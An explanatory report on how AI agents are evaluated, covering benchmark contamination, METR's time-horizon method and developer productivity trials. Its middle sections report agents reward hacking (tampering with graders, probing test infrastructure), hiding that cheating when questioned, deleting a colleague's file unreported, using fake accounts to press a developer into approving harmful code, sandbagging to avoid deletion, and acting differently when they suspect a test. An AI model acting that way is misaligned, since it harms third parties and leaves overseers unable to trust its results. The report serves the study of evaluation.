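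A less drastic option is to publish the tasks behind a password and put a "canary string" in every file. This is a unique sequence of characters that lets developers find the file and remove it from their training data. Other researchers can then inspect the benchmark, but the method works only if every developer filters out these files.

Fresh tasks, written after a model's training data were collected, rule out memorisation without secrecy. They make comparisons over time harder, because a model from March and one from September will have been tested on different tasks. To compare them, the tester has to run the older model on the newer tasks, which is possible only if its developer still offers it. Good tasks also take a long time to write. Maintainers spent 40 hours per task on FrontierCode, so replacing its 150 tasks twice a year would take 12,000 hours at that rate. Copying recent changes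 from public projects takes much less work, but those tasks no longer rule out memorisation once the next model trains on them.

A company can avoid most of these problems by testing agents on its own private code, which the models are unlikely to have seen, and judging the work by its own conventions. This is probably the best of the three remedies for a buyer, but it is close to useless for everyone else because outsiders can't repeat the test or compare the result with one from another company's code.

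None of these remedies makes a test good in other respects. When OpenAI moved to SWE-Bench Pro, it found far fewer signs of contamination, and no model could reproduce a complete repair. But it later withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark because so many of the tasks were broken.

### Reward hacking

An agent can also get a high score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. It might tamper with the grading program, find the answer online, or write code that works only for the cases it expects the tests to check. Reinforcement learning can encourage this because it strengthens whatever behaviour the grader accepts. Badly written graders make cheating easier, but agents also break explicit rules to get past well-written ones.

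The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, looked for cheating in its hacking tests, where an agent has to find a hidden sequence of letters and numbers in a simulated environment. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tried to cheat in some runs. 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, reports rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs). The agents searched the web for solutions, attacked systems outside the task, and probed the test software for the answer. In one task that a set-up mistake had made impossible, the agent set off a security alert by running code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems.

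When asked afterwards, the agents did not reliably admit what they had done, and they said it was wrong less than half the time. AISI relied on another model to read the records, and says this method may have missed some cases. For the ability scores it publishes, its staff also check the records by hand.

In *Every Model Cheats*, a study for the security company Dreadnode, Kouremetis (2026) measured how much cheating inflated the scores of 22 models on 23 hacking tasks. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating, and some models' scores were up to five times too high. Under the strictest instructions against cheating, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and some of the cheating moved from web searches to the test's own infrastructure. A warning led four models to cheat more.

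On long tasks, the result can depend mostly on how cheating is scored. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. R&D World reports a third estimate, which excluded the cheating runs, of 71 hours with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure is the sensible default, but it can understate ability, because an agent that took a shortcut might have managed the task without one.

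### Gray Swan's cheating rates

Some models cheat more often than others, which may distort rankings. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its safety tests, including one for reward hacking. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios use 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

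The last column of the table is a calculation, not a result from Gray Swan. It assumes that each model scores 70% on another benchmark and cheats there as often as it did in these scenarios.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Possible honest success rate behind a score of 70% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 69.2% to 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 65.9% to 70% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 62.0% to 70% |
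| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% | 55.9% to 70% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 19.1% to 70% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 7.2% to 70% |

The lower figure is the score that remains if every cheat earned a pass, and the upper figure is the score if none did. The two figures are close enough for GPT-6.2 Astra that the difference hardly matters, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's score is almost meaningless until somebody has read the runs. If a leaderboard shows both models at 70%, they could be equally capable or more than 60 points apart.

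The tracker's rates are a poor basis for correcting other scores, though. Another benchmark may offer fewer shortcuts, and METR suspects that even the wording of instructions changes how often agents cheat. OpenAI's models cheated more than Anthropic's in AISI's hacking tests, while the newest OpenAI models cheated least in Gray Swan's, but the two sets of tests used different models and tasks. Small differences between models' rates in the tracker are also uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5's rate is 4.1%, for example, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan says it funds its public tests itself, though it also sells private tests to AI developers.

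Teammates can also affect how often agents cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments in which agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, although they rarely did so when working alone. Rejecting the cheat was weak protection, since 34% still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected one. A company that runs agents in teams could therefore see far more cheating than tests of single agents suggest.

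### Recognising a test and saying so

Low cheating rates are measured in tests, and an agent may cheat less when it suspects it is being tested. Researchers call an agent's recognition that it is, or may be, in a test "evaluation awareness". Before Claude Mythos 5.2 was released, AISI gave it an alignment evaluation, which tests whether an AI system behaves as people intend. In 96% of runs, the model considered that it might be in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

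The 96% figure measures how often Mythos 5.2 suspected it was being tested, and all of those runs were tests. A model that was just as suspicious in real use would also score 96%, even if it couldn't tell the two apart. To find out whether Mythos 5.2 can distinguish them, a tester would need to know how often it suspects a test in real use.

Anthropic also found that the model more often said it suspected a test than other recent Claude models did. According to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026), the company says this makes real-world behaviour harder to predict.

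Models can also recognise a test without saying so. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the internal activity of the open model Llama 3.3. The probe could separate test prompts from prompts in real use, and it correctly classed existing safety tests as tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports the same kind of separation in six models. Given one prompt of each type, the best probes would pick out the test more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These results show that the models contain information that distinguishes tests from real use, but not that they use it.

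Counting only the suspicions a model writes down can miss most of them, and can make awareness of evaluations seem to fall when it is rising. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy think tank IAPS, cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

### Acting differently because of it

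Recognising a test is harmless if the agent still behaves as it would anywhere else. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls this consistency "evaluation invariance" and argues that Anthropic has published too little about it. In Anthropic's automated audits of Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity looked for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. A judge found such a link in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema notes that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in behaviour. Both a choice to explain an answer more fully and a choice not to steal a password would count.

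Researchers can test whether evaluation awareness affects a model's behaviour by changing that awareness while keeping the task the same. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn (2025) of the safety lab Apollo Research says that removing evaluation awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced such behaviour. If that held generally, safety tests would make models look safer than they are.

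Recognising a test doesn't seem to affect every model in the same way. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) surveys several studies of this. In one, adding or removing remarks about being tested in the written reasoning of open-weight models had at most small effects on their answers. In another, researchers changed the models' internal representation of being tested, and the effect varied in size and direction from model to model. Editing the written reasoning may also be too weak an intervention, because a model can still recognise the test internally after the sentence mentioning it is deleted.

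AISI's *Propensity Inference* (2026) instead varied features of the test environment, such as whether anyone oversees the agent, whether a harmful action would work, and whether the agent's goals conflict. The researchers recorded how each change affected the models' behaviour and how often the models remarked, unprompted, that this might be a test. Measuring both is useful because a change can affect both. Adding an overseer, for instance, gives the agent a reason to behave, but may also make the environment look more or less like a test, and researchers who recorded only behaviour could not separate the two effects. However, they could count such remarks only for models whose reasoning they could consistently read.

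A model may also behave badly in a test because it has noticed that actions in a simulation have no consequences, as *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out. Something similar happened at AISI in the summer of 2026, but with real consequences. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that Claude Mythos 5 was taking a hacking test with internet access and without its usual safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, it took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve harmful code.

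Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Its stated belief that it was in a test is therefore a poor excuse for the attacks. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the agent's reasoning mentions a simulation.

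Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is due to improved training or greater awareness of being tested. A better score alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

### Why good conduct proves less than success

Awareness of being tested distorts tests of ability much less than tests of behaviour. Suspecting a test does not give an agent skills it lacks, so an agent that breaks into a well-built simulated network has shown that it can do so, as long as it did not remember the answer or cheat. But an agent that can tell what the testers hope to see can behave that way until the test ends. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a system that is both capable of deception and aware of tests could look benign in them and act differently once in use.

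Clean test runs can be much weaker evidence that a model has no serious flaw if the model can recognise the test. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a flaw that would make it misbehave in half of all situations of a certain kind. If the model cannot tell the test from real use, ten clean runs reduce that chance to about 0.01%. If a flawed model would recognise the test and misbehave in only one run in twenty, ten clean runs reduce the chance only to about 6%. The evaluator usually doesn't know which case applies.

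*Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes Anthropic's account of Apollo Research's tests on an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo found no extreme misconduct, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not think the results were much evidence either way. Apollo now argues that outside testers need access to models' internal workings, partly so that they can suppress a model's awareness of being tested and see whether its behaviour changes.

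Success still proves ability, but an agent that recognises a test may fail it on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. This is another reason why failure may not prove inability. IAPS describes a chemistry test in which OpenAI's o3 worked out all the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself.

Sandbagging matters far more in tests for dangerous abilities than in tests a company uses to choose a coding agent. It is a minor worry for the company because an agent that hides its skill is likely to be passed over for one that scores better. But as *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of December 2025* explains, developers add safeguards when a model crosses a set level of ability, so a model that deliberately scored below that level could reach users without them. In December 2025 AISI published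 an exercise that tested ten methods of detecting sandbagging. Without such tools, a tester can at least look closer when an agent fails easy tasks and passes harder ones, though an agent that isn't sandbagging can produce the same pattern.

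## Why do longer tasks cost more to test and give less precise results?

Testers can avoid memorised or recognisable tasks by writing new ones. They can do this often when a task takes a person ten minutes, but not when it takes a month. Tests with month-long tasks therefore usually include only a few, and results from a few tasks don't reliably predict how the agent would do on others of the same length.

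### What one long task costs

A tester can't shorten a four-week task (160 working hours for a skilled person) by dividing it among several people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts work as one long task only if it can't easily be split up. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't qualify, because a thousand people could each do one. Debugging a complex system can count as one long task if each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

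Somebody first has to design the task, with its files, instructions and grader. The maintainers who wrote FrontierCode spent over 40 hours on each task, which at $50 an hour would cost more than $2,000. The first version is often faulty. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revision of the tasks behind its time horizons, removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and updated another 53. The usual reasons were confusing instructions, scoring errors or an easy way to cheat. A tester will probably notice a fault in a ten-minute task the same day, but may discover one in a four-week task only after paying somebody to work on it for most of a month.

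The human baseline can cost far more than designing the task. At $50 an hour, one attempt at the 160-hour task costs $8,000. METR typically times about four attempts per task, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), which would cost $32,000. METR uses only the times of people who succeed, so if half of them fail after working just as long, each usable time costs $16,000.

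A single attempt also measures a task's length imprecisely. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts are within a factor of about three of the task's true length. When researchers or experts estimate the length instead, 80% of their estimates are within a factor of four. Paying one person $8,000 is therefore only slightly better than asking an expert to guess. Averaging four successful attempts would narrow the factor from about three to about 1.6, if people's times on month-long tasks vary no more than on the shorter ones METR studied. This helps explain why METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

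Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so they don't need four weeks, but their runs can still be expensive. The trial in which agents wrote a C compiler cost about $20,000 and produced one result. In 2025, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project led by researchers at Princeton University, spent about twice as much to test nine models on nine benchmarks. It did 21,730 runs, which cost less than $2 each on average.

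Longer runs are also more likely to break down. If the test software has a 2% chance of failing in any given hour, a one-hour run finishes 98% of the time and a 40-hour run only 45% of the time. METR runs each agent six times per task, for a total of about 1,000 runs, most of them much shorter than 40 hours. This should take about a day, but it takes at least one to two weeks because the software breaks, tasks need repairs, and several people have to check the runs flagged for possible cheating. Longer runs take longer to check, and an undetected cheat distorts the result more in a set of ten tasks than in a set of a thousand.

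### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR uses the time a task takes people as a measure of how difficult it is for agents. If several people succeed, it takes the geometric mean of their times, which for times of 2 and 8 hours is 4 hours. The agent then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time:

success probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

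Here t is the human time, h is the 50% time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and the probability is 50%. The logarithms also make every doubling of the human time an equal step, whether from 1 hour to 2 or from 16 to 32. METR chooses the h and β that make the agent's actual successes and failures most probable. It gives less weight to each task in a group of similar ones, so that twenty variants of one task don't dominate the result.

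An agent with an h of 8 hours and a β of 0.6 would have these chances of success:

| Time the task takes a person | Agent's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 2.4 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 86% |
| 1.6 hours | 80% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
| 32 hours | 23% |
| 160 hours | 7% |

The 80% horizon is the task length at which the formula gives 0.8, which happens when β(log₂ h − log₂ t) equals the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39. Dividing by β, which is 0.6, gives 2.3, and halving 8 hours 2.3 times gives about 1.6 hours. An employer who needs the agent to succeed four times out of five should therefore expect it to manage tasks of about an hour and a half rather than 8 hours.

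An eight-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works, and the agent's chance of success on a particular eight-hour task may be far from 50%. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on around a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

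### What a small number of tasks does to precision

Suppose an agent completes five of ten tasks, each about eight hours long. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a success rate p on n tasks. Here it is √(0.25/10), or about 16 percentage points. Near the horizon, the curve in the example falls by about 15 points each time the task length doubles, so an error of 16 points in the success rate throws the horizon estimate off by a factor of about two. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, so based on these ten tasks alone, the horizon could be anywhere from about 2 to 34 hours.

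Running each task many times does less to narrow this range than a tester might hope, because repeated runs of the same task tend to have the same result. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases in METR's data, an agent's runs on a task all succeeded or all failed. If the runs had been independent, this would have happened in about 60% of cases.

Suppose an agent follows GPT-5's pattern, with mixed results on a third of tasks, and has a 50% chance of success on each run of those tasks. Running each of the ten tasks six times instead of once would reduce the standard error only from 16 points to 13, and further runs would hardly reduce it. Running 20 different tasks once each would reduce it to 11 points with a third as many runs. However, new tasks are the hardest expense for testers of long work to afford.

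METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. The interval was so wide that Opus 4.6 could have been far short of the 24-hour prediction or already well beyond 40 hours. The interval extends much further above the estimate than below it because METR had no tasks longer than 30 hours, and so had little evidence of where the model would start to fail.

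Opus 4.6 can be compared with the previous model, Opus 4.5, more precisely than their separate intervals suggest. METR's intervals show how far an estimate could move with an entirely new set of tasks. Both models took largely the same tasks, so an unusually easy set would have raised both estimates. The lower end of Opus 4.6's interval is close to the five-hour estimate for Opus 4.5, but that doesn't mean Opus 4.6 might be no better.

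Adding long tasks makes the estimates more precise. When METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper end of Opus 4.5's confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, the upper end was more than five times the estimate. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

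With so few hard tasks, a handful can change the result a lot. When METR left out the 34 tasks it had made public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from RE-Bench, a set of five AI research tasks in which the agent has to make something run faster or perform better. Anthropic said it had not trained on METR's public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones. METR suspects the drop just shows how much a few tasks can matter. Opus 4.6 seems to be particularly good at the type of work in RE-Bench, and adding or removing two such tasks would have changed its horizon.

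### Why METR doesn't report a 99% horizon

A company that wants an agent to work unattended might care more about its 99% horizon than its 50% horizon. Showing that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time takes about 300 tasks, even if it never fails. An agent with a true success rate of 99% has about a 5% chance of completing 300 tasks without a failure (0.99^300), so a perfect record on 300 tasks is just enough to rule out a lower rate at the usual 95% confidence level.

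The 300 tasks have to be different, since repeated runs of the same few would mostly give the same results. They also have to be of similar length, because a perfect record on ten-minute tasks doesn't show that the agent is as dependable on one-hour tasks. To find the length at which success drops below 99%, a tester would need about 300 tasks in each length band. Even that may be too few, because an agent whose true success rate is 99.5% has only a 22% chance of completing 300 tasks without a failure.

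METR adds that most of the tasks would need to be very short, which makes them hard to design and to time. In the example above, the 99% horizon is less than two and a half minutes. Faulty tasks would also matter much more. If three of the 300 tasks were impossible, a perfect agent would score 99%, but those three would barely affect a 50% horizon. If each task took 160 hours, one timed attempt at each of the 300 would cost $2.4 million.

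### How the shape of the curve affects the result

Fitting a curve lets METR combine evidence from tasks of all lengths, but the curve can distort the result. When METR changed Opus 4.6's data so that the model succeeded in every run on tasks shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed data showed better performance than the real data.

This happens because β is the same for tasks of every length, so occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten the whole curve, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve became steeper, which lowered the 50% horizon but nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to over 2 hours. METR also tried several other kinds of curve. The reasonable ones lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. All of these changes were within METR's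 confidence intervals, mainly because the intervals are so wide.

Rankings depend less on the curve. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) uses a public collection of maths problems that people solve by programming to compare METR's formula with one in which the chance of success shrinks by a constant proportion for every extra minute of human work. The two formulas gave similar rankings and horizons of the same order of magnitude.

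But curves with the same horizon can give very different predictions for much longer tasks. For an agent with an 8-hour horizon, METR's formula with a β of 0.6 gives a 23% chance of success on a 32-hour task, and the other formula gives 6%. A company that wants to give agents week-long jobs needs to test some jobs of that length to choose between those figures.

In October 2026 Nguyen and Fithian questioned whether a task gets harder by the same amount each time the human time to complete it doubles. They reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models with a curve that could be steep in some places and flat in others. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with length except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same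 on METR's chart.

The flexible curve was also better on all twelve measures at predicting results on tasks left out of the calculation, which is a good reason to prefer it for short tasks. It mostly changes the horizons of older models such as GPT-4o, and some of those horizons move outside METR's original intervals.

The change matters less for the latest models, but the reanalysis gives reason for caution about their horizons too. Nguyen and Fithian point out that there is no reason to expect the relation between task length and difficulty to stay regular beyond 30 hours, where METR had no tasks. We can't be very sure that it is regular even between 8 and 30 hours, because METR had only 31 tasks in that range and estimated the lengths of most of them. If difficulty hardly rises between, say, 40 and 200 hours, a small improvement in a model could look like a huge leap in its horizon.

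### What if the human times are wrong?

METR's calculation treats each human time as exact. Its longest tasks probably include several whose lengths it overestimated, because an overestimate can place a task among the longest. An agent gets too much credit if it completes a task listed at 20 hours that really takes 10. METR made a rough correction for this, which lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by between 25% and 40%. The result is very uncertain because the method adds more random error to the human times, measures how the horizon changes, and extrapolates back to zero error.

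Leaving out failed attempts causes an error in the other direction. Suppose two people finish a task in 6 and 8 hours, and two others give up after 10. METR would record about 6.9 hours, the geometric mean of the two successful times, although the typical person in this group needs longer. When ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for failed attempts in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, horizons rose by 28% to 47%. This correction is about as large as METR's but in the opposite direction, so making only one of them could make the estimate worse.

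ErnestScribbler's November 2026 reanalysis also allowed for error in human times that were estimated or based on only a few attempts. This widened the confidence intervals by just 14%, which suggests that the choice of tasks adds much more uncertainty than random error in timing them. An error that affects every task in the same way is more serious. If the people METR timed were faster or slower than typical professionals by as much as individuals usually differ from one another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. A measured horizon of 8 hours could then actually be 3.5 or 18 hours.

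### Why the growth rate is steadier than the horizons

Such an error would hardly affect estimates of how fast agents are improving. If all the human times are 2.3 times too long, every model's horizon is too long by the same factor, and the time the horizon takes to double stays the same. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth.

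A large error in one model's horizon has a limited effect on the estimated doubling time if the period is long enough. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes when it came out in March 2023. Opus 4.6 came out 35 months later with a horizon of 12 hours, which means about 7.5 doublings, or one every 4.7 months. The doubling time would be 5.5 months if Opus 4.6's true horizon were at the bottom of the interval, 5.3 hours, and 3.5 months if it were at the top, 66 hours. The ends of the interval differ by a factor of more than 12, but the doubling times differ by a factor of only 1.6. A trend through many models depends even less on any one of them.

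METR's revision of its tasks had a similar effect. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and GPT-5's rose by 55%, but the doubling time since 2023 fell by only about 20%, from 165 to 131 days. The choice of period matters at least as much as the choice of tasks. With the revised tasks, METR found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, but only 89 days since 2024. Extending the trend for another year gives a 3.6-fold increase at the slower rate and a 17-fold increase at the faster one.

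An error that grows with task length would also change the measured growth rate. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, and has asked METR for the data to do so. If stronger people did get the harder tasks, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and horizons have grown faster than METR's chart suggests. Witkin suspects the opposite, that the right experts would finish the long tasks much faster than METR's participants did.

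### When length or price is a poor guide to difficulty

A time horizon is useful only if agents fail more often on tasks that take people longer. This is true of METR's software tasks overall, but not of all work. Nguyen and Fithian cite an earlier METR study in which the time people needed had little relation to success at understanding videos. They also cite Mertens and colleagues (2026), who found a weak relation across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

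Price is no more reliable than length as a measure of difficulty. On SWE-Lancer, the benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job did not track how often agents succeeded. A client may pay more because a job is urgent or because few freelancers want it, and neither makes the job harder for an agent. Before paying for month-long tasks, an evaluator can use cheaper ones to check whether length predicts failure in that kind of work. If it doesn't, longer tasks may increase the cost of testing more than the difficulty.

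### METR's update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR published new results from longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present evidence on abilities that could speed up AI research. Their title describes these "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities" as "improving rapidly" and "getting harder to measure".

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. This fits the earlier results, because at that rate a 12-hour horizon in February would reach 40 hours in a little over six months. The 3.6-month doubling time is also between the two that METR found with its previous tasks, which were 4.3 months since 2023 and 2.9 months since 2024.

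The "working week" figure is less certain than the trend because the lengths of the new tasks are estimates, and METR's earlier estimates were often wrong by a factor of two or more. The result also doesn't mean that an agent can take over an employee's week, which includes meetings, interruptions and work that no program can grade.

METR also included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful. But it also quotes METR describing newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year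 earlier.

Those two statements are hard to reconcile, and the second gives a better idea of the change. If testers count only useful designs, the count can stay at zero while the designs improve from hopeless to nearly good enough, and then may jump suddenly when the designs pass the threshold. Scoring the quality of each design avoids this problem but takes more of the experts' time.

Judgement tasks are expensive to test even when short, because an expert must assess every new attempt. Experts also disagree, as the researchers did over the proposals in *TASTE*, so a tester may have to pay several to assess each attempt. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

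OpenAI has found a similar gap, according to Newsroom America. Its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. But the employees' tasks were both more difficult and harder to check, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap was due to judgement and how much to difficulty.

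## Do test scores predict how agents perform in real use?

OpenAI's models did worse on its employees' tasks than on METR's, but METR's tasks could still help OpenAI choose a model if the models that scored highest on them were also the most useful to its staff. Checking this requires benchmark scores and results from real use for the same models, which few organisations have.

### What a test of prediction needs

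To check whether a test score predicts performance in real use, an evaluator has to measure both for the same agent, with the same model, scaffold and spending limit. The tested work also has to be comparable to the real work. For example, an evaluator can reasonably compare an agent's score for fixing bugs with the share of its fixes that a company still uses a month later. Comparing the score with the company's profits would make little sense, because profits depend on so many other things.

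The way staff assign jobs can also hide a real relation between test scores and performance. Suppose they give simple refunds to a weak agent and disputed ones to a strong agent. Both agents might succeed on 90% of their jobs, and a benchmark that scores them 30 points apart would wrongly appear not to predict performance. A company could avoid this by assigning jobs at random, but the weak agent would then handle some of the disputes.

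Benchmark publishers rarely see how customers use an agent, and a company that uses agents may have long records for only one or two of them. METR runs both benchmarks and trials with software developers, but according to its *Progress Report* (2026), it is still studying how benchmark success translates into real-world impact.

Epoch AI comes fairly close to comparing test scores with real use, because it has tested models on its own staff's work and also ranks models on a general index. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the index in October 2026, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. On the work tasks, however, Fable 5.1 was level with GPT-6 Astra. Epoch gave the work tasks to only six models, which is too few to measure how closely index scores track performance on them.

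### METR's developer trial of early 2025

METR has also measured usefulness directly, by testing whether AI tools make people faster. Between February and June 2025, it ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they already knew. One participant, Domenic, worked on jsdom, a JavaScript project that reproduces much of a web browser.

The developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR then decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The developers recorded how long each task took. Because the same people worked both with and without AI, and the tasks were split at random, differences in developer skill and task difficulty should mostly have cancelled out.

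Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut the time by 20%.

The best models of the time could complete about half of the hour-long tasks in METR's benchmark, yet AI slowed these developers down instead of speeding them up. But the participants were the people AI was least likely to help, since they already knew their projects so well. The 19% slowdown was also measured too long ago to describe current agents. The gap between the developers' estimates and their measured times will stay relevant for longer, because many companies still judge AI tools by asking their staff.

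### Why the follow-up gave no clear answer

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers took part along with 47 new ones, and they worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. METR (2026) published the results in February:

| Developers | Change in time when they could use AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
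| Same developers returning, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objected to online posts that presented the 18% as an established gain. METR thinks AI probably did speed up these developers, and by more than the figures show, because the trial had trouble measuring the cases where AI helped most.

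Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably contributed. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours, and AI halves the time for four of them but makes no difference to the other six. AI would reduce the total from 100 hours to 80, but if the developer submits only the other six, the trial will find no effect.

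Developers also left some tasks unfinished when they had to do them without AI. One completed none of them.

Using several agents at once also made time savings harder to measure. If two tasks that used to take two hours each now run side by side and both finish after two hours, the developer has done the work in half the time. But a developer who records two hours for each task will report no improvement.

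*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, estimated speedups of 5% to 25% depending on the context. But no reanalysis can recover the tasks that developers never submitted. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials that give every developer the same fixed tasks. Fixed tasks would stop developers from holding work back but would also make the trial more like a benchmark.

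A survey is easier to run, but the first trial showed how unreliable people's impressions can be. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents typically said that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and had tripled their speed. They also estimated that it had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's trial was measuring a slowdown. Both results could be right, because the survey and the trial covered different groups and value isn't the same as speed. But METR's staff gave lower answers than any other group, possibly because they knew about the trial.

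### Helping a person and replacing one

METR's trials measured how much AI helps a person, whereas most agent benchmarks measure how often an agent finishes a task alone. An agent can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

Suppose a task takes a person 60 minutes, and an agent that tries it first succeeds half the time. The person has to check the result and do the whole task if the agent has failed. The average time is

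checking time + (1 − success rate) × time without the agent

Suppose a task takes a person 60 minutes, and an agent that succeeds half the time tries it first. The person checks the result and redoes the task if the agent failed. If checking takes 10 minutes, the person's work takes an average of 10 + 0.5 × 60, or 40 minutes, a third less than without the agent. If checking takes 40 minutes, the average is 70 minutes, and the person would be faster without the agent. An agent with a 50% success rate on a benchmark could therefore speed up one team and slow down another.

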